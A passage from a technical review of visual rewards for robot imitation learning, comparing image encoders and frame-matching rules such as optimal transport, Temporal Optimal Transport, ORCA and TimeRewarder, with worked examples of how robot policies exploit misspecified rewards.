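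These results are encouraging for transport on real images, but the 95% is a rough figure. Each round had 30 trials per task, so if 10 of them failed, missing one failure would lower the accuracy by 5 percentage points. FLOAT also adjusted its threshold during the rollouts whenever it missed a failure or raised a false alarm. Telling success from failure is also easier than ranking several successful rollouts by how much a user likes them.

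Detecting failures is also easier than providing a reward because the policy isn't trained to lower the transport cost that FLOAT measures. A policy rewarded for lowering that cost might learn to fail in ways that still look like a demonstration.

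## Simulated experiments that change only the encoder

A reward can rank recorded videos well and still train a poor policy, so researchers also test it by having a robot practise with it. To isolate the encoder's effect, they keep the transport reward and the learning algorithm fixed, swap the encoder, and compare the resulting policies. In two such studies from 2023, Tian et al. found that every general-purpose encoder they tested failed, while Hu et al. found that several worked well.

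### Six encoders for one arm

Tian and colleagues' main test is the grouping task with the simulated Franka arm. The policy receives the true state, so the encoder affects only the reward. A rollout counts as a success if the robot completes the task with a high true reward.

| Encoder | Training on this task | Success on grouping |
|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 150 rankings | about 70% |
| Temporal cycle consistency | 500 demonstrations | about 10% or less |
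| MVP, tuned | images of the simulated scene | about 10% or less |
| MVP | none | about 10% or less |
| R3M | none | about 10% or less |
| ImageNet ResNet-18 | none | about 10% or less |

A policy trained on the true reward also succeeded about 70% of the time. RAPL's reward was therefore about as useful as the true reward it was meant to recover, and its remaining failures may come more from the learner or the length of training than from the encoder.

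RAPL also kept most of its success rate with fewer rankings. In their 2024 extension, Tian and colleagues report success rates of about 65% with 100 rankings, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25.

The clutter task adds distracting cubes and colours, and it is also physically harder. The gripper's fingers can't push a rectangular block steadily, so the arm has to grasp one block and use it to push the other. RAPL reached about 65%, again close to the result with the true reward, while the other encoders stayed at about 10% or less. The extension reports about 70% for all the Franka tasks, probably a rounder figure for the same runs. Tian and colleagues didn't include temporal cycle consistency in this comparison.

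The result shows that an encoder can learn from rankings to give less weight to distracting objects that appear in its training videos. The experiment didn't test unfamiliar objects added to the table after training. It also didn't test backgrounds that differ between the robot's video and the expert's, because both worked in the same kind of scene.

### Why a progress encoder rewards pushing one object

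Temporal cycle consistency failed even with 500 demonstrations of the task. Tian and colleagues attribute the failure to the way it counts pushing a single object as progress.

A small example shows how this works under a transport reward. Suppose both objects start 40 cm from the goal and 5 cm apart, and a perfect progress encoder outputs one number, the share of the total pushing that is done:

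$$p = 1 - \frac{d_1 + d_2}{0.8}$$

with the distances in metres. The expert pushes both objects together, so the three frames of the expert video have the embeddings 0, 0.5 and 1. Take the difference between two embeddings as the frame cost, and count the true reward as 0 once both objects are at the goal.

| Rollout | Embeddings | Total transport reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0, 0, 0 | −0.50 | −0.45 |
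| Delivers one object and stops | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | −0.17 | −0.68 |
| Delivers the objects one at a time | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0 | −0.42 |
| Pushes both together | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0 | −0.23 |

Delivering one object removes two thirds of the transport penalty, although by the true reward it is worse than doing nothing. The last two rollouts get the same transport reward, but a robot that starts with random movements is much more likely to bump one object towards the goal than to push two at once. It is therefore rewarded for the wrong behavior early on, and later training gives it no incentive to change.

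The trained encoder may have measured progress poorly, as well as not capturing the gap between the objects. Tian and colleagues plotted diffuse transport plans for it, which a perfect progress encoder wouldn't produce. The success rate can't confirm this, because it could be low if the robot delivered the objects one at a time or if it seldom delivered them at all.

### The two-dimensional tasks

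Tian and colleagues also ran experiments in X-Magical, a simple two-dimensional world where a stick-shaped robot pushes objects to a goal. The progress baseline in these experiments uses closeness to a goal image as its reward instead of optimal transport, so comparing it with RAPL changes both the reward formula and the encoder.

Averaged over five training runs, RAPL succeeded about 80% of the time when the user wanted the robot to avoid an off-limits zone, and about 60% when the user wanted two objects pushed together. Both rates are close to those with the true reward. Tian and colleagues report that RAPL did significantly better than both the progress baseline and direct reward prediction, although they later call direct prediction competitive in this world.

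The most useful control is the version of the pushing task described earlier, in which only progress matters. The progress baseline did about as well as RAPL on it, although RAPL's training was more stable. The baseline's reward was therefore enough to learthe pushing task, and the preference missing from that reward is a good explanation for the baseline's failure on the original version.

They didn't run this control with the Franka arm, where the progress encoder feeds a transport reward. If that robot had learned to deliver the objects once grouping no longer mattered, we could attribute its failure to the preference. If it had still failed, the encoder would have had a more basic problem with the scene.

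### Other explanations for RAPL's lead

All the Franka policies trained for the same number of epochs, which may have disadvantaged encoders whose rewards policies learn from slowly. In the X-Magical avoiding task, for example, a policy trained with RAPL took 10 epochs to reach 70% success, while one trained with the true reward took 100. A plausible reason is that RAPL's reward uses expert videos that show a safe route, while the true reward only penalises the robot after it gets too close to the zone. If Tian and colleagues had stopped training after 20 epochs, even the true reward might have looked poor.

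They checked for slow learning with direct prediction. After 350 epochs, the policy was earning a high reward from the predictor, but its true success rate was still near zero, so it had learned to maximise the wrong thing. The same check would be valuable for the five other transport encoders. If their policies had already come close to the expert videos in embedding space, more training would be unlikely to help. If the transport cost was still high and falling, the experiment may have ended too early.

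The size of the rewards could matter too. Tian and colleagues train the policies with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that adds a bonus for varied actions to each reward:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \bigl(r_t + \alpha H_t\bigr)$$

Here $H_t$ is the entropy of the policy's action distribution, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the bonus. If all of an encoder's embeddings point in nearly the same direction, its rewards differ only slightly, and the bonus can outweigh those differences. The encoder would then do badly even if the differences were correct. Rescaling the rewards or adjusting $\alpha$ for each encoder would reduce this risk.

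RAPL also had much more help than the other encoders. Its simulated rater used the same reward that decides whether a rollout succeeds. The videos came from a set that Tian and colleagues had balanced so that low and high true rewards were about equally common, which gave RAPL many examples of failure. Someone collecting videos for a real user couldn't balance them this way, because they wouldn't yet know the user's reward.

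The progress encoder was trained on more videos than RAPL, but without information about which ones the user liked. R3M, MVP and the ImageNet encoder were trained without any information about the task. We should expect RAPL to do better under these conditions, though perhaps not by 60 percentage points. The fairest comparison is with the ImageNet encoder, which also uses a ResNet-18. MVP is a vision transformer, so its result reflects a difference in architecture as well as training.

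Direct prediction used the same 150 rankings and failed, so the rankings alone weren't enough. It did somewhat better with 300. Tian and colleagues say RAPL still outperformed it "by 75%", which is ambiguous. If RAPL's success rate was 75% higher in relative terms, the predictor's was about 40%. If the predictor's success rate was 75% lower than RAPL's, it was about 18%, which better fits their description of the improvement as slight.

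Grouping and clutter also test the same preference, for keeping two objects together. The only other preference tested is for avoiding a zone, in a two-dimensional task. The results are good evidence that rankings can fix an encoder that doesn't capture what the user wants. They are weak evidence for comparing the other encoders with each other, because all of those scored near the bottom.

### Fourteen encoders under ROT

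Hu and colleagues covered many more tasks, none of which involves a preference about how the robot reaches the goal. Eight are from Meta-World, including hammering, opening a door and picking an object out of a bin. Eight more are from Robosuite, where a Panda arm or a Jaco arm with jointed fingers lifts objects, opens doors and fits pegs into holes. The last five are in a simulated kitchen, where a Franka arm turns a knob, switches on a light and opens a microwave and two cupboard doors. The objects' positions vary in the Meta-World and Robosuite tasks, and the arm's starting pose varies in the kitchen tasks.

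Nine of the encoders are ResNet-50 networks: MoCo v2, SwAV, SimSiam, DenseCL, PixPro, VICRegL, VFS, R3M and VIP. The other five are vision transformers: MoCo v3, DINO, MAE (masked autoencoder), iBOT and CLIP. For each encoder and task, Hu and colleagues ran ROT three times with a single demonstration. Each run lasted a million simulator steps, followed by 100 test rollouts. They summarised the runs by the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores.

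The successful joint-embedding encoders included MoCo v2, VICRegL and DINO. R3M averaged 25%, and only MAE did worse. PixPro and DenseCL, which learn to match small regions of an image, also did fairly badly, although one might expect recording local detail to help with tracking objects. Hu and colleagues conclude that a transport reward needs features that describe the image as a whole.

With behaviour cloning, R3M came first, VICRegL was close behind, and iBOT was the best transformer. VICRegL, which learns both local and global features, is the only encoder reported to be among the best with both methods. It seems a sensible first choice for anyone who wants one encoder for both the policy and the reward.

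To explain why the two rankings differ, they trained a single linear layer on each encoder's kitchen features to predict 57 numbers about the scene, such as joint positions and object locations. Encoders with lower prediction error tended to do better at behaviour cloning in the kitchen (correlation −0.78). A linear layer and a cloned policy can both amplify a faint feature, but a transport reward can't.

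With the transport reward, task success has a correlation of 0.91 with nearest-neighbour accuracy, but this is based on only ten encoders. MAE is lowest on both measures, with a nearest-neighbour accuracy of 27.4% and almost no success at the tasks. One extreme point like this can account for much of a correlation among ten, so it would help to see the correlation without MAE.

Another weakness of the experiment is that the policy's input comes from the same encoder that computes the reward, so changing the encoder changes both. Hu and colleagues argue that the quality of the reward is what matters, because MAE failed even though ROT also uses behaviour cloning to help the policy. But the behaviour cloning also used MAE's features, and it had only one demonstration to learn from. The argument is stronger for R3M, whose features had already worked well as input to a policy. Giving every policy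 the true state, as Tian and colleagues do, would show whether the reward was responsible.

Three runs per task may also be too few to show whether small differences among the leading encoders are real. When Hu and colleagues trained policies with the simulators' own rewards, the encoders' order depended on the environment and even on the random seeds. CLIP did very well on Meta-World but came last on Robosuite, and repeating the Meta-World experiment with six new seeds changed R3M's success rate by around 25%. Hu and colleagues found that comparing R3M and VFS reliably took 40 or more runs. Results with ROT were much more consistent across environments, so the failure of MAE and the gap between R3M and the best encoders are probably real.

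R3M and masked autoencoders gave poor transport rewards in both studies. Tian and colleagues didn't test the encoders that succeeded in Hu and colleagues' study, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other about general-purpose encoders. A further experiment could run MoCo v2 or DINO on the grouping task with true-state policies. If the robot delivered both objects but one at a time, this would show that a general-purpose encoder can measure progress well enough and fails only to capture the user's preference.

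### Network size and a block that matches the table

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, compared encoders with 18, 50 and 152 layers (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152), using a transport reward that also accounts for the order of the frames. The two larger networks reached similar success rates, and ResNet-18 did worse. Fu and colleagues conclude that a reasonably good encoder is usually enough. Their result supports this only for size, because all three networks came from a standard library of image classifiers. They didn't test whether a different kind of training would help more than extra layers.

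Their other results help answer whether an ordinary ImageNet classifier can provide a useful transport reward, which Hu and colleagues left open. With ResNet-50 and a standard transport reward, their policies averaged 28% or 36% success on nine Meta-World tasks, depending on the discount factor. They succeeded at pressing a button more than 85% of the time with either discount factor. These policies received the simulator's state, so the encoder affected only the reward. An ImageNet classifier can therefore work for some tasks. Tian and colleagues may have got such poor results because their task was less forgiving, because they used the smaller ResNet-18, or both.

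Fu and colleagues also show a failure that they attribute to the encoder. In one task, the robot arm has to move a brown block into a hole in a table of nearly the same colour. In a typical failed rollout, the arm makes the expert's movements and ends in the right place, but leaves the block behind. They think the encoder sometimes misses the block against the table. The robot then gets almost the full reward for copying the expert's arm movements.

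Colour can't explain every failure of this kind. In other failed rollouts, the arm makes roughly the right movements but doesn't pick up a red block or a blue stick, both of which should be easy to see. The encoder may register these objects, but with the arm still contributing more to the distance between embeddings. Repainting the brown block would be a simple test. If the robot then learned to pick it up, camouflage was the cause, and if it still copied only the arm, the weighting of the features would be the more likely cause.

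### Newer encoders, lighting and cameras

Several papers from 2026 test newer encoders or altered scenes in related methods. They don't use these encoders to compute a transport reward on video frames, so their results can't confirm or overturn the 2023 rankings, but they are relevant to the same weaknesses.

*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) compares five encoders: DINOv2, V-JEPA 1, two sizes of V-JEPA 2, and V-JEPA 2.1. A latent world model predicts the embeddings that would follow from each of several candidate plans, so the robot can choose the best one. The paper measures regret, which is how much worse the chosen plan is than the best candidate. On Push-T, a simulated pushing task, all five encoders led to more regret than ranking the plans at random. On Meta-World, only V-JEPA 1 beat random ranking. A newer encoder therefore doesn't guarantee useful distances.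 However, the predictions may be at fault rather than the embeddings. A transport reward doesn't need predictions, because it compares frames the camera has already recorded.

Hu and colleagues found that the best encoder depends on the learning method. *The Imitator Game* (2026) reports a similar result for policies that receive a video as their instruction and use no reward. A masked autoencoder again came last, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the type of policy. With ACT, success on familiar tasks was 81% with DINOv2, 79% with SigLIP2 and 72% with VideoMAE, a masked autoencoder for video. With Diffusion Policy, switching to VideoMAE cut success from 67% to 14%.

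A transport reward also needs an encoder that can distinguish neighbouring stages of a task. *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL* (2026) compares frames one, three or five steps apart, using both DINOv3 and an encoder trained for its own reward. It reports that its own encoder can separate even consecutive frames of a drawer opening. This check takes little compute, so it can be run before training a policy for a million simulator steps. It is only a first check, though, because an encoder could separate consecutive frames by the position of the arm alone.

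As described earlier, Luu and colleagues got encouraging results when they tested with changed lighting, textures and backgrounds, but the robot never received a transport reward computed from the altered images.

Moving the camera can be more disruptive. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (October 2026) measures how much a learned reward changes when the robot does the same thing but is seen from a different view. It compares its method, DiTaR, with an existing method, ReWiND, on ManiSkill, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Turning the view by between 4 and 32 degrees changed ReWiND's reward roughly 4 to 11 times as much as DiTaR's. With a second camera, the total reward changed by 18.5% for ReWiND and 3.2% for DiTaR.

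A change in the reward doesn't always harm the policy, as the earlier illustration with a constant background showed. In one Meta-World example from the paper, zooming in lowered one method's reward and raised another's for much of the rollout. ReWiND's reward was also lower but still rose as the task progressed, so a robot could probably still learn from it. A camera angle that hides the gap between two objects is the more serious risk.

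## Simulated experiments that change only the matching rule

When a robot arm copies the expert's movements but leaves the block behind, the encoder may have missed the block, or the rule for matching frames may be at fault. Fu and colleagues (2024) and *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025) both favour the second explanation, because optimal transport ignores the order of frames. Both keep the encoder fixed and compare matching rules. The 2025 paper proposes a reward called ORCA (Ordered Coverage Alignment).

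### Order and pace

A rollout that shows the expert's frames in reverse has a transport cost of zero, because reordering the frames only reorders the rows of the cost table, and the rows of the transport plan can be reordered to match.

A robot can't usually begin at the goal, but Fu and colleagues give a more realistic case. The expert waits in one position and then moves to a second. A robot that moves to the second position at once and then comes back produces the same frames in a different order, so its transport distance from the expert is also zero, although it ends in the wrong place. Some wrong orders are physically impossible, since a ball can't reach the basket before something lifts it. Stacking consecutive images, as ROT can, also helps distinguish the order.

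Pace is a separate problem, because the equal-mass rule makes the robot copy the expert's pauses. Suppose the expert video shows start, start, start, partway, goal. One robot goes directly to the goal and stays there, so its frames show start, partway, goal, goal, goal. Another never finishes, and its frames show start, start, start, partway, partway. The transport cost is 0.32 for the robot that finishes and 0.08 for the one that doesn't. Matching the frames strictly in order gives the same costs, because both robots go through the stages in the right order.

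### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping, a technique from the 1970s, matches the first frames of the two videos with each other and the last frames with each other, and never goes backwards in between. Any number of rollout frames can match one expert frame, so the videos can differ in pace.

The drawback is that the robot can stall, as the ORCA paper shows with an agent on a grid. Suppose a robot in a corridor moves at most one cell per frame, and the frame cost is the number of cells between it and the expert. The expert's three frames are at cells 0, 1 and 5, because someone sped up the end of the video. A robot that walks to cell 5 has a total cost of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, from cells 2, 3 and 4. A robot that stops at cell 1 has no cost until its last frame, which has to match cell 5 and has a cost of 4. Both get the same total reward, however long the second robot waits. If the expert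 had jumped to cell 6, the total cost would be 6 for walking there and 5 for stopping at cell 1, so the robot would get more reward by stopping.

### Temporal Optimal Transport

Fu and colleagues keep the transport plan and make two changes. The first is to compare short stretches of video instead of single frames. Their context cost averages the frame costs over the next $k$ pairs:

$$\hat{C}_{tj} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{h=0}^{k-1} C_{t+h,\,j+h}$$

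Two frames now have a low cost only if the frames that follow them are also similar. In the three-frame example with $k = 2$, if the last frame is repeated where a stretch runs past the end, the reversed rollout has a cost of 0.27 instead of zero, and the rollout that stays partway has a cost of 0.23. Zhu and colleagues describe a related method from 2024, Aligned Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport. It pairs each frame with the one a fixed number of steps later and compares these pairs, using an embedding trained to reflect where the agent is heading.

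The second change is a mask. Rollout frame $t$ may match only expert frames $t - w$ to $t + w$, so early frames can't match late ones. In the Sinkhorn algorithm, this means setting $K_{tj}$ to zero outside the band and then updating the rows and columns as usual. (The main formula in the paper applies the mass rules to the whole plan, which would let mass avoid all cost by moving outside the band. The derivation in the appendix applies them inside the band, as the method requires.)

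The mask assumes that the robot and the expert work at about the same pace. A wide band weakens this assumption, but it also lets frames match out of order again.

Fu and colleagues tested the method on nine Meta-World tasks, with two expert videos per task and five training runs. The goal moved between episodes. The rewards came from a fixed ResNet-50 image classifier, with $k = 3$ and $w = 10$. The table gives success rates for all nine tasks and for a subset of three. Automatic discount scheduling, explained below, uses plain transport with a changing discount factor.

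| Method | Average | Basketball | Pushing with a stick | Opening a window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transport, γ = 0.99 | 27.8% | 0% | 0% | 54.0% |
| Plain transport, γ = 0.9 | 35.5% | 76.6% | 48.8% | 22.4% |
| Automatic discount scheduling | 35.9% | 42.2% | 20.0% | 43.6% |
| Temporal Optimal Transport | 61.1% | 94.4% | 97.6% | 55.2% |

Temporal Optimal Transport uses a discount factor of 0.9, so the fairest comparison is with plain transport using the same factor, which it beats by about 26 percentage points. But when the arm had to push a small cylinder to a target, Temporal Optimal Transport succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 14% for plain transport with a factor of 0.99.

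Removing either the mask or the context cost lowered performance. The mask mattered more for opening a door, and the context cost for pushing with a stick. Centring the mask on the most similar expert frame worked slightly better than centring it on the expert frame at the same time step.

Fu and colleagues also tested the assumption of equal pace by keeping only every second, third or fourth frame of the expert video. On the basketball task, success fell from 94% to 92%, 77% and 44%. Pace may not be the only reason for the drop, because skipping frames also removes information about what the expert did.

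### Automatic discount scheduling

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling*, keep the transport plan unchanged and change how much later rewards count. They noticed that on the basketball task, a robot rewarded for matching only the beginning of the video quickly learned to grasp the ball. When rewarded for matching the whole video, it swept the ball out of view and moved its empty gripper to the basket.

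While practising, the robot sometimes did lift the ball, but then dropped it or failed to carry it to the basket. Those rollouts earned more than sweeping the ball away at the beginning and much less later. Suppose sweeping earns one unit of reward less than lifting at each of steps 1 to 20 and one unit more at each of steps 41 to 100. With a discount factor of 0.99, the early loss is worth 18.2 and the later gain 30.3, so the robot learns to sweep. With a factor of 0.9, the loss is worth 8.8 and the gain only 0.15, so it learns to lift.

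This would explain why lowering the factor helped so much with basketball in Fu and colleagues' table. But a low factor makes the robot neglect the end of the task, so Liu and colleagues start with a low one and raise it as the robot improves.

Their program measures progress by finding the nearest expert frame for each rollout frame and writing down its position in the video. If the positions are 1, 2, 4, 2, 6, 5, 7, the longest strictly increasing run that one can pick out, skipping entries where necessary, has five numbers: 1, 2, 4, 5, 7. A rollout that follows the expert in order gives a long run, and a jumbled one gives a short run. The program considers the first $k + 1$ steps, and raises $k$ by one if the rollout's run is at least 90% as long as the shortest run between two expert videos. The discount factor is then

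$$\gamma = 0.2^{1/k}$$

so every reward after step $k$ has a weight of at most 0.2. The factor is 0.85 when $k$ is 10 and 0.98 when it is 100. As described, the method needs at least two expert videos, because it compares them with each other to set the standard.

With ten videos per task, eight training runs and an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, the method had the best final success rate on seven of nine Meta-World tasks, though the abstract claims all nine. It also beat plain transport with any of four fixed discount factors, and generally did better than raising the factor on a preset schedule. The encoder and the transport plan stayed the same in the fixed-factor comparison, so at least part of plain transport's failure on these tasks came from how the learner weighed the rewards over time.

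Liu and colleagues also tested two simpler rules. Rewarding the robot directly for the length of its increasing run worked poorly, possibly because once every frame's nearest match is in order, the reward gives no further guidance on how to get closer. Rewarding closeness to the final expert image also worked poorly on six tasks, whereas Guzey and colleagues' robot hand did better with a goal image than with the whole video.

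Discount scheduling did much worse in Fu and colleagues' tests, where it averaged about the same as plain transport with a fixed discount factor of 0.9. They moved the goal between episodes and used two videos instead of ten, so the standard for progress depended on a single pair. The results also varied widely between runs. On the stick task, the average was 20% with a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what you'd get if one run in five always succeeded and the other four never did.

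### ORCA's rule for covering frames in order

ORCA asks how well the robot has covered every expert frame in the right order by a given moment. It starts by turning each frame cost into a number between 0 and 1:

$$q_{tj} = e^{-\lambda C_{tj}}$$

This plays the part of the probability that rollout frame $t$ reaches the stage shown in expert frame $j$. The coverage $V_{tj}$ is the probability that the robot has reached stages 1 to $j$ in order by time $t$. It is the larger of two values:

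$$V_{tj} = \max\{V_{t-1,j},\; V_{t,j-1}\,q_{tj}\}$$

The first value carries over what the robot has already achieved. The second applies if the robot is covering stage $j$ now, and it can be high only if the robot has already covered the earlier stages. For stage 1, which has no earlier stage, the second value is just $q_{t1}$. If the expert video has $M$ frames, the reward is

$$r_t = V_{t,M-1}\,q_{tM}$$

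The last factor uses only the current frame, so the robot has to stay at the goal to keep earning the full reward. The robot earns reward at every step, so reaching the goal earlier also increases its total reward.

The table compares the rules on the three-frame example, with $\lambda = 1$, as in the ORCA paper, and no entropy or context costs. The mask allows a difference of one frame. Only the order within a column matters, because the scales differ.

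| Rollout | Plain transport | Masked transport | Time warping, per frame | ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.97 |
| Reversed copy | 0 | −0.53 | −0.67 | 1.10 |
| Stalls, then reaches goal | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.07 | 1.42 |
| Stays partway | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 1.65 |

ORCA penalises the reversed copy, but it also scores a rollout that stays partway higher than one that stalls and then reaches the goal. This is partly because the rollout ends as soon as the robot arrives. If both rollouts continue for three more frames without moving, the one at the goal scores 3.88 and the one partway scores 3.29. The soft scoring also contributes to this ranking. Skipping the partway stage still gives a coverage of 0.82, because the start looks fairly similar to that stage.

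Working through the recursion gives a formula that is easier to interpret:

$$r_t = \exp\Bigl(-\lambda\Bigl[C_{tM} + \min_{t_1 \le \dots \le t_{M-1} \le t}\;\sum_{j=1}^{M-1} C_{t_j j}\Bigr]\Bigr)$$

ORCA matches each expert frame to one rollout frame, in order, and adds up the costs of these matches. Unmatched rollout frames add nothing to the total, so pauses in the expert video no longer force the robot to pause.

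Transport penalizes every rollout frame that looks unlike the expert's, but ORCA doesn't. If a user wants an object kept out of a zone, the robot could push it through the zone between two expert frames and lose only time. ORCA also adds up mismatches over the expert video instead of averaging them. A mismatch of 0.05 at every frame leaves a reward of 0.61 if the video has 10 frames, but only 0.05 if it has 60, so the same $\lambda$ is much stricter with longer videos.

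The ORCA paper proves that covering a missing stage before moving to the next one raises the reward, and that moving towards the next stage instead of waiting does too. Both proofs compare otherwise identical rollouts. They don't show that a learner will find the right behaviour, and ORCA has bad local optima. In one experiment, the arm had to pick up a stick and push a bottle with it. Trained with ORCA's reward alone, it went directly to the bottle, because its starting position was close enough to the stick to earn partial credit for the earlier stages. The standard version of ORCA therefore uses Temporal Optimal Transport for the first half of training.

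### Results with misaligned and aligned videos

The ORCA paper tests these rules on ten Meta-World tasks with one expert video each. To misalign a video, it keeps the first fifth at normal speed and speeds up the rest by five to ten times. All the frame-matching methods use a fixed ResNet-50, cosine costs and a context of three frames. The policy receives the simulator's state and the time. The threshold baseline is a hand-written rule that moves on to the next expert frame once the learner's frame is similar enough to the current one.

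The score is the number of steps the robot spends in a successful state, divided by the number the expert spends in one. A robot that finishes sooner than the expert can therefore score more than 1.

| Matching rule | Misaligned videos | Aligned videos |
|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| ORCA without pretraining | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Threshold | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Temporal Optimal Transport | 0.11 | 0.43 |
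| Plain transport | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Dynamic time warping | 0.01 | 0.21 |

ORCA's advantage with misaligned videos is large compared with the standard errors, which are at most 0.04. ORCA also scored higher than Temporal Optimal Transport in further tests on three tasks, which used videos with random parts slowed down or sped up.

Order explains little of the gap in the main test. After the editing, the first fifth of the task takes up between 56% and 71% of the expert's frames, so both transport methods reward the robot for spending more than half its time on that part, whether or not they respect order. When the pace matched, plain transport did about as well as Temporal Optimal Transport. They also scored about the same on door-opening (1.22 and 1.20), although Fu and colleagues had found the mask especially useful for that task. One reason may be that the plain version here already had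 context costs, which are one of the two parts of their method.

Different scoring may be another reason. Fu and colleagues count a rollout as a success if the robot has solved the task at the last step. A robot that solves the task only at the last step would pass that test but score close to zero here. This could explain why Temporal Optimal Transport reached 94% on basketball in their paper and only 0.08 in this one, even with an aligned video. The score used here also suits ORCA, whose reward encourages finishing early.

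The entropy weight may also have been a poor choice for the plain transport baseline. It was 1 on Meta-World, the value at which staying partway scored better than a perfect copy in the earlier three-frame example. Temporal Optimal Transport used the same weight, but its mask limits how far the blur can spread. Plain transport still scored 0.47 with aligned videos, so the weight didn't prevent it from learning. A smaller weight would be worth testing before attributing plain transport's score of 0.04 entirely to the matching rule.

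Without pretraining, ORCA scored lower than plain transport when the videos were aligned. Pretraining made up the difference, notably on opening a door, where it raised the score from 0 to 1.45. ORCA without pretraining did better with misaligned videos than aligned ones. The sped-up videos have only about a third as many frames, so there are fewer mismatches to add up, which may have made the reward easier to learn from.

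### Rewards for whole videos and for progress

A video encoder can take account of order without any matching rule. *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) encodes the whole rollout as one vector with S3D, the video model that Luu and colleagues also used. It encodes the expert video, or a written description of the task, in the same way and rewards the robot for the similarity of the two vectors. It first reduces each rollout to 32 frames, and gives the reward only at the last step. In the paper's own tests, policies trained with this reward did two to three times as well as policies from two adversarial methods, before any training on the true reward. The paper didn't compare this reward with transport.

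The ORCA paper tests RoboCLIP, which failed on all ten misaligned tasks. With aligned videos it averaged 0.05 and succeeded only at closing a door. RoboCLIP gives a single reward at the end of each episode, which makes it hard to learn which actions helped. The comparison isn't quite fair to RoboCLIP, because software problems meant it was run with a different learning algorithm from the original.

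*TimeRewarder*, published at a conference in 2026, learns a reward for progress instead. It trains a network on pairs of frames from expert videos to predict how far apart they are in time. For frames $u$ and $v$ of a video with $T$ frames, the target is

$$d_{uv} = \frac{v-u}{T-1}$$

Training includes pairs in both directions, so the target is negative when $v$ comes before $u$. The robot's reward at each step is the predicted distance from the previous frame to the current one. With the three-frame expert video, a perfect predictor gives 0.5 for each step forwards and −0.5 for each step back. A reversed rollout therefore totals −1, and a pause receives a reward of 0.

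A perfect predictor's rewards add up to the difference between the last stage and the first. A robot that jumps from the start to the goal gets the same total as one that passes through the middle, so this reward penalises going backwards but not skipping a stage. The predictor can also confuse two visits to the same place. The paper gives the example of a hand that passes one point on its way to open a drawer, four steps from the end, and again on its way back, one step from the end. A network that receives single frames would learn to predict the average, 2.5 steps. Giving it several recent frames can allow it to distinguish the two visits.

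On nine of ten Meta-World tasks, *TimeRewarder* had the highest success rate and learned fastest among methods that included plain transport and automatic discount scheduling. It reached almost perfect success on nine tasks within 200,000 steps. This is strong evidence for the method as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the matching rule, because the training setups also differ. *TimeRewarder* tunes its encoder on 100 expert videos per task, and its policy learns from a success signal as well as the progress reward. ORCA uses one video, a fixed encoder and no success signal.

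### When the distance between frames is wrong

Better matching rules haven't removed the failures that seem to come from the encoder. When ORCA fails on Meta-World, the arm often follows the expert's general movement but misses details, such as lining up the gripper with the object. The paper suggests this may be because the distance between frames mostly reflects the arm. It also reports that no method did well at pushing the small cylinder with a misaligned video, and attributes this to noisy distances caused by the object's size. The encoder must capture some information about the cylinder, since plain transport scored 0.25 on the same task with an aligned video. Repeating the misaligned test with an encoder trained to locate the cylinder would show how much of the failure comes from the distances.

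Liu and colleagues did change the encoder while keeping the matching rule fixed. Performance fell when they replaced the ImageNet ResNet-50 with R3M, and rose when they fine-tuned the ResNet-50 on the expert videos. Discount scheduling helped with all three encoders, so a better encoder and a better schedule each improved performance separately.

The clearest case comes from ORCA's experiments with a simulated humanoid, which had to stand and move its arms into one of four poses. With ready-made encoders, the rewards were so noisy that training failed under every matching rule. The researchers therefore trained a ResNet-50 on 9,038 labelled images to predict the humanoid's joint positions, and used the distance between predicted positions as the frame cost. The network could still predict an upright pose when the humanoid had fallen over, so they also reduced the reward for images unlike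 those in its training set. They added a separate reward for staying upright.

Each expert video consisted of ten images that moved smoothly from the first pose to the last. The score is the number of successful steps out of 120:

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| ORCA without pretraining | 62.7 |
| ORCA | 43.3 |
| Plain transport | 14.7 |
| RoboCLIP | 11.9 |
| Threshold | 10.4 |
| Temporal Optimal Transport | 6.6 |
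| Dynamic time warping | 5.1 |

ORCA scored 43.3, about three times as high as plain transport, and without pretraining it scored just over four times as high. The abstract says ORCA scored 6.6 times as high as the best method that matches individual frames, but that figure compares it with Temporal Optimal Transport, which scored lower than plain transport. Pretraining lowered ORCA's score here because Temporal Optimal Transport had taught the policy almost nothing. ORCA's advantage also varied by pose. For lowering both arms, plain transport scored 30.4, close to ORCA's 33.4 and above the 19.7 of ORCA without pretraining.

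## When the expert has a different body

The frame cost for the simulated humanoid could be based on predicted joint positions because the expert and learner had the same joints. A person's hand and a two-fingered gripper have different joints and look different. A hand or arm at work fills much of the picture and moves in almost every frame. A robot with the same body as the expert can reduce the body's share of the frame cost to zero by copying the expert's movements, but if the bodies differ, some of that cost remains whatever the robot does.

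A constant remainder would do little harm, like the constant background in the earlier illustration. But the robot controls how much of its own body the camera sees. Suppose one number in the embedding records how far an object has moved towards the goal, and it goes 0, 0.5, 1 in the expert video. The expert's hand adds a vector $h$ in some other numbers, and the robot's arm adds a vector $a$ in others again. With squared Euclidean distance, a frame pair with object numbers $o_R$ and $o_E$ costs

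$$(o_R - o_E)^2 + \lVert h \rVert^2 + \lVert a \rVert^2$$

Suppose both squared lengths are 0.5. A robot that moves the object exactly as the expert did has a transport cost of 1. If the robot instead moves its arm out of the shot and does nothing, the last term disappears. The missing hand still adds 0.5 and the object adds 0.42 on average, so the cost is 0.92. Because this cost is lower, the robot gets a higher reward for moving its arm out of the shot than for doing the task.

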